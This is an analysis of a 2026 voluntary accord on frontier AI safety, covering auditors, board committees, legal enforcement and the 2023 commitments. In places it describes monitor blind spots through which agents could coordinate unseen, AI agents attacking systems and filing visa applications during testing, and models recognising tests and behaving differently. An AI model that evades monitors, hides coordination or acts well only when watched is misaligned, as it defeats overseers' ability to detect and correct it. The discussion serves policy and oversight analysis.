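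OpenAI has since shown that it can put safety ahead of its schedule. It paused some training after July, kept its largest planned run on hold and halted the release of GPT-6.1 in September. Altman also said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". These choices were expensive, and they are evidence against critics' claim that profit always comes first. But OpenAI made them after the attack, when carrying on as before had also become expensive. In the spring, when only a few employees were worried and the public knew nothing, OpenAI put the release date first. An in-house team is most useful at that stage, but it would need the authority to stop a test, which the accord doesn't give it.

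## Outside auditors and board committees

Executives can overrule an in-house safety team, so the accord adds two layers of oversight that they control less directly. An outside auditor examines the company's controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the auditor's findings.

### What the auditor does

The third layer calls for an independent "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work. An auditor examines an organisation by reading its rules, sampling its records and checking that staff followed the rules, while an evaluator examines a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does.

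Suppose a company requires a monitor to watch every agent with internet access. An auditor would pick fifty of last month's experiments and look for the monitor's log of each. An evaluator would have an agent try to reach a forbidden website and see whether the monitor reacted. A thorough examination needs both, but the word "or" allows a company to hire just one of them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that neither background automatically qualifies somebody to assess every part of an AI system.

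In December the White House described the job differently, saying the companies had agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Monitoring is continuous work that belongs to the first layer, and an auditor that took part in it would later have to assess its own work. Officials probably worded the statement loosely.

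Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord requires independence but doesn't define it, and Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She imagines an auditor that helps design a developer's controls, accepts a narrow scope for its audit and then reports favourably on those controls.

Similarly, in the year before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so a tough audit would have put more than the audit fee at risk. An accounting firm can also be an AI developer's reseller or customer. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Claude to about 470,000 employees. A big accounting firm may therefore have a commercial interest in the success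 of the model whose controls it is checking, and the accord doesn't rule that out.

Competition between auditors could make audits less thorough. If one firm asks for six months and the raw logs, while another asks for three weeks and a folder of documents, a company in a hurry will be tempted to choose the second. Careful firms will lose business until they lower their standards. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules partly to protect conscientious auditors from being undercut. Desai runs Schellman, which also sells assessments of AI systems. Both firms would gain from rules that shut out unaccredited rivals, but the concern could still be valid.

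### What the auditor needs to see

Researchers usually distinguish several kinds of access, including black-box access, which lets an auditor only send a model questions and read the answers, and white-box access, which also lets it inspect the model's internal workings. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. They added another category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

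The last category probably matters most for the accord, because the auditor's job is to judge the controls. The auditor needs a complete list of experiments, since a company could otherwise show it only those a monitor covered. It also needs unedited logs and the chance to talk to staff without their managers present. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed the agents' odd behaviour in May, but the company's leaders didn't grasp its importance. An auditor would have struggled to learn that from the logs alone.

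The accord guarantees none of this access. METR and Redwood Research's review of the July attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing so far to an outside audit of a signatory's controls. The review was serious, but OpenAI confined it to one week in July, so it did not cover the missed warnings in May. A signatory could limit its auditor in the same way without breaking the accord.

The auditor's report has no set form either, so it could be a single sentence saying that the controls operated as intended. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings, so that nobody mistakes a narrow check for a general endorsement. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, has recommended that AI auditors also disclose their methods and their criteria for independence.

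Companies may object that a published report would help attackers. Britain has a reasonable compromise for ordinary companies, whose boards declare whether their most important controls are effective. *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, from the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, tells boards to explain how they reviewed their cyber controls but to leave out the technical details. A signatory could publish the same sort of statement about its monitoring without revealing much to attackers.

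### What the committee does with the report

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and a board committee is a small group of directors responsible for one subject. Under the fourth layer, as Mascellino notes, the committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems reported to it, which is a heavier duty than reading reports.

The accord gives the committee no specific powers to carry out that duty, so each board has to decide what powers to grant. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns. Another signatory could also comply by setting up a committee that only receives a quarterly presentation.

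A director usually counts as independent if he or she has no significant ties to the company, but that doesn't guarantee independence in practice. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace a director who opposes him. SpaceX now owns xAI and has taken its place in the December commitments, so the committee will presumably consist of directors who also oversee rocket and satellite businesses.

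The directors also don't have to know anything about AI. *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of corporate directors thought board members need expertise in cybersecurity. Boards have dealt with cybersecurity for decades, and directors who understand how an agent might evade a monitor are surely much rarer than directors with cybersecurity expertise.

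Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, recommend more active oversight. They write for EY, an accounting firm that sells audits and advice to the same boards, so their guidance is also marketing. The advice is still sensible, because a committee that only reads what managers send it won't know what the managers have left out. The simplest remedy would be for the committee to hire its own technical adviser. Federal law already lets the audit committees of listed companies hire advisers at the company's expense.

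### The financial model

The drafters seem to have borrowed the design from company accounting. Governance Authority's *Internal Control*, an entry in a reference work on compliance, says that managers usually design and run the controls, internal auditors evaluate them and the board oversees both. Adding an external auditor and an audit committee produces a structure very close to the accord's four layers.

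American listed companies follow this pattern because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed. The act requires managers to assess their company's financial controls every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion on them. The act also provides several things the accord lacks.

A financial auditor has a standard to judge against. Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* notes that companies commonly use the COSO framework, named after the group of professional bodies that publishes it, and that the assessment covers both the design and the operation of controls. The auditor asks whether a control would prevent the error if it worked as designed, and then whether it did work that way, but the accord mentions only the second question.

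Facebook's history shows the danger of a narrow check. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, ordered Facebook to hire an outside assessor of its privacy controls every two years. PwC examined the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and found that the controls were working effectively enough. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through an app developer. Facebook later estimated that the data might have come from as many as 87 million people.

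The FTC then imposed a stricter order, which took effect in 2020. It created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required the assessor to report to that committee and gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said. Zuckerberg also had to certify compliance to the FTC personally, with penalties for a false statement. When he drafted the accord, he had therefore already spent several years under a binding version of the third and fourth layers. The accord resembles the order, whether or not he had it in mind, but does not include the certificate or the regulator.

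Accountants who sign financial audits also have to pass exams and hold a state licence, which the state can revoke, but anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. NTIA has suggested that AI auditors may need certification to ensure their expertise and independence and to protect the sensitive information they handle.

Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial audit firms and can punish them. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the figure overstates the general problem. But licensed professionals who knew they might be inspected did these audits, and no one inspects AI auditors under the accord.

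Investors who lose money can sue a financial auditor over a misleading audit opinion, which gives the auditor another reason to be careful. An AI auditor's duties come mainly from its contract with the developer, and that contract may limit the damages the auditor owes for mistakes. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network after the auditor has approved the developer's monitoring. The hospital could try to sue the auditor for negligence, but it would have to persuade a court that the auditor owed it a duty, and it could hardly claim to have relied on a report it never saw.

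It would be unfair to expect all of this from one page. Congress set up the financial regulator in 1934 but didn't add an inspector of auditors until 2002. For most of that time the accountants wrote their own auditing standards, so an industry's own rules can be a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) similarly calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. But Congress took over from the accountants because their own rules hadn't prevented Enron.

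Some of the missing parts, however, do not require a statute. At a listed company, the audit committee hires the auditor, sets its fee and settles disputes between the auditor and managers. The signatories could have copied that arrangement in one sentence, and any of them can still adopt it.

### A gap found a week before launch

A week before a developer releases a new agent, for example, an auditor might compare the tools the agent can use with the data the monitor reads. The auditor might find that the monitor reads the agent's commands and web traffic, but not the comments that agents leave for one another in a shared code repository. Two agents could use those comments to plan a break-in without setting off an alarm. This fault is realistic, since OpenAI's troubles also began with a note that one agent left for others.

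The auditor tells the engineers that afternoon. They reply that nobody designed the monitor to read comments, so it is operating as intended and the complaint is out of scope. They have a point on a literal reading of the accord, and there is no procedure for settling the disagreement. Desai considers a similar dispute, over a security flaw in a frontier model, and says the evaluator must be able to stand behind the evidence, though this takes some courage if the developer can hire another firm next year.

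If the auditor insists, it could still hold the finding for a report due in March, because the accord directs the auditor's reports to the board committee but sets no deadline for them. The in-house team must make sure somebody repairs the monitor, but it doesn't have to warn the committee any sooner.

A diligent auditor would call the head of the committee on Tuesday. No rule requires the committee to hold a special meeting. If it meets on Wednesday, it learns that the engineers need ten days to extend and test the monitor. The committee must ensure that the engineers make the repair, but the accord does not specify whether they must finish it before the launch.

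If the directors ask the chief executive to delay a launch and the chief executive refuses, the auditor can't stop it, and the directors' options depend on the powers their board has given them. They could appeal to the full board, which can overrule a chief executive, but that helps little at a company where the chief executive also controls the votes.

So the company releases the agent on Monday, with the repair due later in the week. It doesn't have to tell its customers about the gap, or the other five signatories, whose monitors may have the same gap, although their regular meetings would be an obvious place to do so. The government's task force told developers in October to report rogue behaviour, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. But no agent has misbehaved yet, so the instruction may not apply. The auditor has probably signed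 a confidentiality agreement, and may only be able to resign quietly.

Federal law gives a financial auditor a way out of this position. An auditor that finds a probable illegal act that matters to the accounts must report it to the full board if managers don't deal with it. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the commission its own report within another business day, whether or not it resigns. The parallel is imperfect because a blind spot in a monitor isn't illegal, but the signatories could write a similar rule into their auditors' contracts.

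In practice, many chief executives would wait the ten days if their directors asked, because ignoring an outside auditor's written warning would look terrible after an accident, and plaintiffs' lawyers would find the warning. This is the best argument for the two layers as they stand. When OpenAI's employees warned about monitoring in the spring, they wrote to the executives who wanted to keep the schedule. Under the accord, a similar warning from the auditor would also go to directors who don't run the schedule, even if they can't change it.

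### What a serious audit would take

Auditing researchers have proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels that shows how much an audit has established. At the lowest level, the auditor works for a limited time and takes much of what the company says on trust. At the highest, the auditor checks continuously and could detect a company trying to deceive it. The researchers recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord doesn't specify a level, so six audits could differ greatly in depth and all count equally.

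The same researchers want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates risks in the model (such as dangerous capabilities), in the surrounding systems (such as monitoring and incident response) and in governance (such as the rules for escalating a concern). OpenAI's main failures, the unmonitored tests and the warning that never reached the right people, lay outside the model, so an evaluator who tested only the model would have found neither.

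The 2025 paper considers who should do the internal auditing. A company can employ its own team, hire an outside firm, or put an in-house chief auditor in charge of outside specialists. The mixed arrangement is attractive for AI because few companies employ enough people with the right skills, but the specialists' firm might later become the external auditor and check its own work. American law forbids one firm from filling both roles for company accounts. The signatories' only safeguard against this is the word "independent", which is undefined.

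An audit also goes out of date. The Financial Reporting Council reminds British boards that assurance at one point in time "does not imply enduring protection", and AI developers change their systems faster than most companies do. In July, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages again three days after its security team had cut them off, so a favourable audit in between would soon have been worthless. Desai describes a new scheme from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC. It combines a standard examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests are better than annual ones, but an agent's behaviour can change within days.

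Even a good audit achieves little if the company ignores it. *Outsider Oversight*, a study that draws lessons for AI from audits in other fields, points out that companies can do this, and that well-executed audits of AI hiring tools have been open to misuse by the companies that commissioned them. A signatory could easily advertise that it had passed an audit while keeping the report private.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. The paper that proposed the assurance levels calls for many more auditors soon, with oversight of their work and clear rules on liability. Accounting firms have plenty of people who can check whether a control exists, but far fewer who could design a test in which an agent tries to escape. Groups such as METR and Redwood have the technical skill, but they are small, and all six signatories want an auditor in the same month. Demand will grow further in 2028, when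 Illinois starts requiring yearly audits of large developers.

#### Models that recognise a test

The evidence an auditor collects may be misleading, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which matters here because the accord's promise about hacking mainly concerns agents.

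Those models are now old, and their successors are probably better at it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass an evaluator's tests and then misbehave when customers use it. A model may also mistake a real website for part of a test and attack it without "meaning" any harm, although Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5 with a more realistic transcript suggests that this mistake doesn't always explain such attacks.

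This is a reason to put more weight on auditing the controls than on questioning the model. An auditor can test a monitor by inserting a record of a forbidden action into the data it reads and seeing whether it raises an alarm. The result doesn't depend on whether any model behaves honestly. The auditor can also study logs of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Neither method is complete. A monitor that catches a crude planted violation may miss one that a capable model has disguised, and OpenAI has admitted that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. An honest auditor would have to report how much its conclusions depend on that reasoning.

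### Appointments by December 2026

The signatories have until the end of December to hire auditors. Neither The Jerusalem Post's report of 4 December nor Stan's account of 6 December names an auditor chosen by any signatory or a board committee created for the purpose. OpenAI could presumably use its existing Safety and Security Committee.

If the committees meet by their target date of 31 January 2027, an auditor hired on the last day of December will have had only a month to work, so the directors will probably receive a work plan and few findings. The meeting will still be their best opportunity to settle what the auditor may see, how quickly it must report a serious fault, and whether a launch must wait until the fault is fixed.

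## Who oversees the accord, and what a breach would cost

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is not a category in American law. Courts usually enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives something in exchange. In *Mills v. Wyman*, an 1825 Massachusetts case, a father promised to pay a stranger who had nursed his sick adult son, then changed his mind. The judges thought he had a moral duty to pay but refused to make him. The six signatories are in much the same position, because on paper they got nothing for their promises and the accord gives nobody the right to enforce them.

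*Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary's objections that AI can't conceive of morality and that few people associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The accord binds companies, not their models, so the first objection misses the point. The second is a little unfair to the executives, some of whom evidently worry about what they are building. But if those scruples don't prevent a model from harming an outsider, that person has no remedy.

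A promise that isn't a contract can still have legal consequences, however, and since October the accord has also had official overseers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people and of one person who would oversee the accord. Scribner and colleagues reported that he expected to choose an "AI czar" within three or four days, after consulting Johnson and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Slightly later than that, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which early reports had called an "AI Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The headline *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Chen, 2026) gives Clayton the title of AI czar, which Sacks used to hold.

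Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, the members also include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. These eight people, close to the promised ten, all serve or have served in Trump's administration. They are not independent of the president who signed the accord, even though it calls for independent auditors and directors.

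The force has a much wider job than the accord. Trump wants it to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan notes that this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. At the October meeting, the leaders also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. They did not discuss any new laws or rules.

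The force had already acted once by then. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and the force responded with its instruction to report rogue behaviour and fix it at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Michael is to build the reporting system, which should warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). But Trump created the force without an act of Congress, so it can't fine a company that fails to report. Its leaders would have to use the powers of their own offices, such as Ferguson's power to investigate companies or the power of Michael's department to buy from them.

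On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates for auditors, safety teams and board meetings. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. That seems fair, since two months earlier the accord had neither dates nor anyone to ask about them. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) points out that the repercussions for a company that doesn't comply are still unclear. The task force also has no obvious way to find out whether a company has complied. Under the December commitments, each company's board committee reviews its own company's compliance, and no commitment requires it to send the review to the government.

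The White House's statement on the meeting included a joint reassurance about cryptography, the mathematics that protects data. The Jerusalem Post reports that the force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct, but officials who issue reassurances jointly with the companies they oversee will find it awkward to contradict those companies later.

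### Deceptive claims and the FTC

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices under a statute much older than the accord. It must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

A company can be penalized for breaking a promise even if the promise was voluntary. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges about how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code of conduct. Google didn't have to adopt the code, but it did have to tell the public the truth about whether it complied.

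Some of the accord's wording is precise enough to support an FTC case. If a signatory tells customers in February that it complies with the accord, but it has no outside auditor, the FTC would have a good case because the absence of an auditor is a plain fact. A dispute about whether an auditor is independent would be harder to win, since the accord doesn't define "independent". The word "robust" is too vague to support a case, because almost any set of controls could be called robust.

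The promise that models won't hack into systems is precise about the result, but it concerns the future, and a broken promise isn't necessarily a deceptive one. The FTC would probably argue that the company had implied it already had controls good enough to keep the promise. The company would reply that it had tried, and that "unintended" is open to interpretation. The December statement makes the FTC's case slightly harder, because it refers to access in "unexpected ways" and asks companies only to announce a process for putting the relevant controls in place. A defence lawyer could exploit the difference between the two texts.

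A first violation usually costs a company little, because the FTC generally can't fine it for a first deceptive claim. Instead, the agency seeks an order, often lasting twenty years, that tells the company what to do. If the company breaks the order, it can be fined. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order on privacy.

The FTC is already investigating two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is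 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The investigation began in the summer, before the accord existed, so the FTC evidently didn't need the accord to start it. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice without pointing to any promise, if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The accord adds public statements that investigators can compare with the documents they receive.

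Ferguson's two jobs could conflict. As a vice chair of the force, he will hear early about problems at the companies, which should help his investigators. But Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and a finding that a signatory had broken the accord would embarrass Trump, who also signed it. The FTC did widen its investigation after the signing, which is some evidence that it won't ignore a breach.

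### Investors and government buyers

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about its safety. Someone who bought shares on the stock market has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that the falsehood caused the loss. The test is easier when a company first sells shares to the public, because investors who sue over its registration documents don't have to prove that it acted knowingly or recklessly. This matters for Anthropic, whose prospectus has already leaked, and for OpenAI if it goes ahead with the sale Altman has delayed.

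Judges tend to dismiss cases about general statements of good intentions. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, broke the ethics code that the company had promoted, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because such codes express aspirations. Most of the accord reads like an ethics code. Statements about specific events are riskier for a company. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility when it knew that it had already happened. A signatory could make the same mistake if its auditor found in January that a monitor had not been checking half of the company's agents, and in March the company told investors that its monitoring "could" fail.

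Government contracts would be a more direct way to enforce the accord. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Four of them, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, later joined the accord. These deals came four months before the accord, which is not part of a contract unless an agency writes it in. But an agency could require the four layers in its next contract and withhold payment from a company that didn't comply. Under the False Claims Act, a company that lied about its compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses, if the government proved that the lie was material to the payment.

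A clause like this would need no new law. It could also apply to Microsoft and Amazon, which have deals with the department but didn't sign the accord. But it wouldn't apply to Anthropic or Meta, which are not among the eight, unless another agency used it. And a department that relies on a model for military work may be reluctant to cut off the supplier over a late audit.

### People harmed by a model

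If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the developer as well as the auditor. To win a negligence case, it would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused damage. Many state courts would be reluctant to find a duty if the hospital lost only money.

The accord could help with the second step, because courts often let juries consider an industry's customs and a company's own rules as evidence of what a careful company would do. If a developer had publicly promised to monitor its models and left this agent unmonitored, a jury might well hold that against it. The accord's vague wording would matter less than in a contract case, because the accord would only be evidence. Following the accord wouldn't be a complete defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owner of two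 tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires.

State attorneys general may be the most likely to use the accord in court. They can enforce state laws against deception, many of which allow penalties for a first violation, and they don't answer to Trump. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These suits concern what a chatbot tells people rather than agents that hack, but a state could make the same argument against a signatory whose conduct contradicted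 its promises under the accord.

Breaking even a vague promise can damage a company's reputation, whether or not anyone proves the breach in court. Trump was relying on this when he said that the companies themselves were "at stake". But the public first has to find out about the breach, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish anything. Large customers, such as a bank buying access to Claude or ChatGPT, can ask for the auditor's report before they sign and write the four layers into their own contracts. If enough customers did that, the accord would become binding through ordinary contracts, although only those customers could enforce it.

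### Rivals as police

Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", but they would probably be reluctant to do so in court. They have the expertise to spot a rival's false claim and a commercial reason to expose it, and federal law lets a company sue a competitor whose false advertising is likely to cost it sales. Google could, for example, sue OpenAI for advertising an independent audit that never took place. But OpenAI's lawyers would then demand to see Google's audit, and each of the six companies probably has enough that it would rather not explain in public to make such a suit unattractive.

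Punishing a member together would be legally dangerous for the other companies. Nvidia has the most power over the others because they need its chips. It may generally choose its customers, and could decide by itself not to supply a company that broke the accord. If it agreed with that company's competitors to cut off the supply, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, rejecting their defense that they were fighting piracy.

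Antitrust law also limits what the signatories can agree to at their regular meetings. A plaintiff must prove that competitors made an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, but they usually judge joint safety standards by their effects. The four layers should be fairly safe legally because they restrict neither prices nor output. A joint promise to train fewer models would be much riskier, even if the motive were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work.

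On 18 September, eleven days before the companies signed the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers have a difficult case to make, because competitors can express the same opinion in public without having agreed on anything. They need evidence of an agreement to slow down, and the accord doesn't really supply it, because the companies signed it after the suit began and it deals with audits and doesn't slow development.

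Future plaintiffs would have a stronger case against the meetings, where the six could write standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit packed a standards association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. When a plastic conduit manufacturer sued, the Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers immunity from antitrust liability.

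Trump's signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits. When oil companies argued in 1940 that officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, the Supreme Court answered that only Congress could have authorised it. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice. The FTC and the Justice Department could say that companies may share incident reports and test methods but must not discuss prices or release dates. This wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who could still claim triple damages, but it would remove an excuse for not sharing warnings.

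Altman is right about most safety work, including everything in the accord. Amodei's concern is more reasonable when applied to a joint slowdown, which he wants and which antitrust law makes risky.

### A light pact or a law

Speed is the main advantage of a light pact. The companies agreed on a text in about a week, and nine weeks after the signing the accord had overseers and dates. Congress has been stuck for much longer, and a statute is hard to amend once the technology has changed. Sacks's praise for companies "accepting responsibility" and Londono's more cautious welcome for Cato make most sense as support for a light pact on these grounds.

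*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation as a possible next step. Clayton knows the model well because he chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. The SEC oversees FINRA, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong. Without a similar law for AI, a developer expelled from its organisation could keep selling its models.

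Pascal thinks the whole approach is inadequate. Rugaber and colleagues quote him saying the "only way" to reduce the harms is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. "Only" is a slight overstatement, since OpenAI paused training and halted a release without a law requiring it. But OpenAI did so after the attack on Hugging Face, and Pascal could fairly answer that he wants companies to be that careful before an attack.

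Liability alone wouldn't achieve that in the worst cases, because a court can't collect more than a company has. A developer that might cause losses greater than its own value, as in the kind of attack Amodei fears, has too little reason to prevent the losses beyond that value. This is a good argument for rules that apply before a release, which is presumably why Pascal asks for regulation as well as liability.

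The legal routes also give the signatories an incentive to be vague, because nearly all of them work better against precise promises. A company that publishes a detailed roadmap for its controls on 31 December will give the FTC, its investors and fifty state attorneys general something specific to hold it to. A competitor will be much safer publishing a page of generalities, and its lawyers will probably advise it to do so. Unlike a voluntary pact, a law could correct this by requiring the same minimum detail from everyone.

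Supporters of the accord can reply that lawmakers will be able to copy the best of the roadmaps later, which is better than guessing now. That plan is reasonable if somebody intends to write a law, but Trump opposes a law and his task force has not discussed one so far. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' board committees are due to meet.

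## How earlier voluntary promises turned out

Five of the accord's six signatories had already made safety promises to the Biden administration. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Nvidia and seven other companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI, which Musk launched in July 2023, was the only one of the six that did not join.

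Each company promised to have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous flaws, a practice known as red-teaming, and to share what it learned about risks with other companies and governments. It also promised to protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model. It would reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, label AI-made images and sound, and report publicly on what its models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments, on researching social risks and helping with problems such as climate change, were much looser.

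The accord covers less ground than the 2023 text. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) counts only four substantive points in it. But the accord reaches further into how a company runs itself, because it gives a role to the company's board and to auditors of its controls, which the 2023 text did not. The 2023 text was better on openness, because it asked companies to publish reports and share information with governments. Its July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover GPT-4 and its rivals, a loophole the accord avoids.

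*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody withdrew these commitments when Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI. The companies had said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Five of the signatories are therefore still bound, at least morally, by both these commitments and the Accord.

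### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, to check whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights. Two of the researchers separately searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

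The average score was 53%, and Apple's was the lowest at 13%. The five companies that later signed the accord averaged about 71%, well above the rest. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government, by giving a federal testing institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection had shown that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources.

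By contrast, all sixteen companies had reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Companies have a commercial reason to describe their products' abilities even without a promise to the president. The companies also averaged 92% on labelling, but many earned those points because they didn't make images or sound. Overall, they seem to have kept the promises that cost little or helped sales, and to have left the least evidence of keeping those that required spending money on security or giving safety staff power.

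The study measures disclosure, as the researchers acknowledge. A company that guarded its weights very well but said nothing about it would score zero, and companies can have decent reasons for keeping quiet about security. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company was also doing something that contradicted it. They also couldn't tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same anyway.

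OpenAI had the highest score, but eighteen months after the study's cut-off it had the worst documented failure of internal controls. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. That judgement was based on its published documents, but it seems apt now that the two employees' warnings are public.

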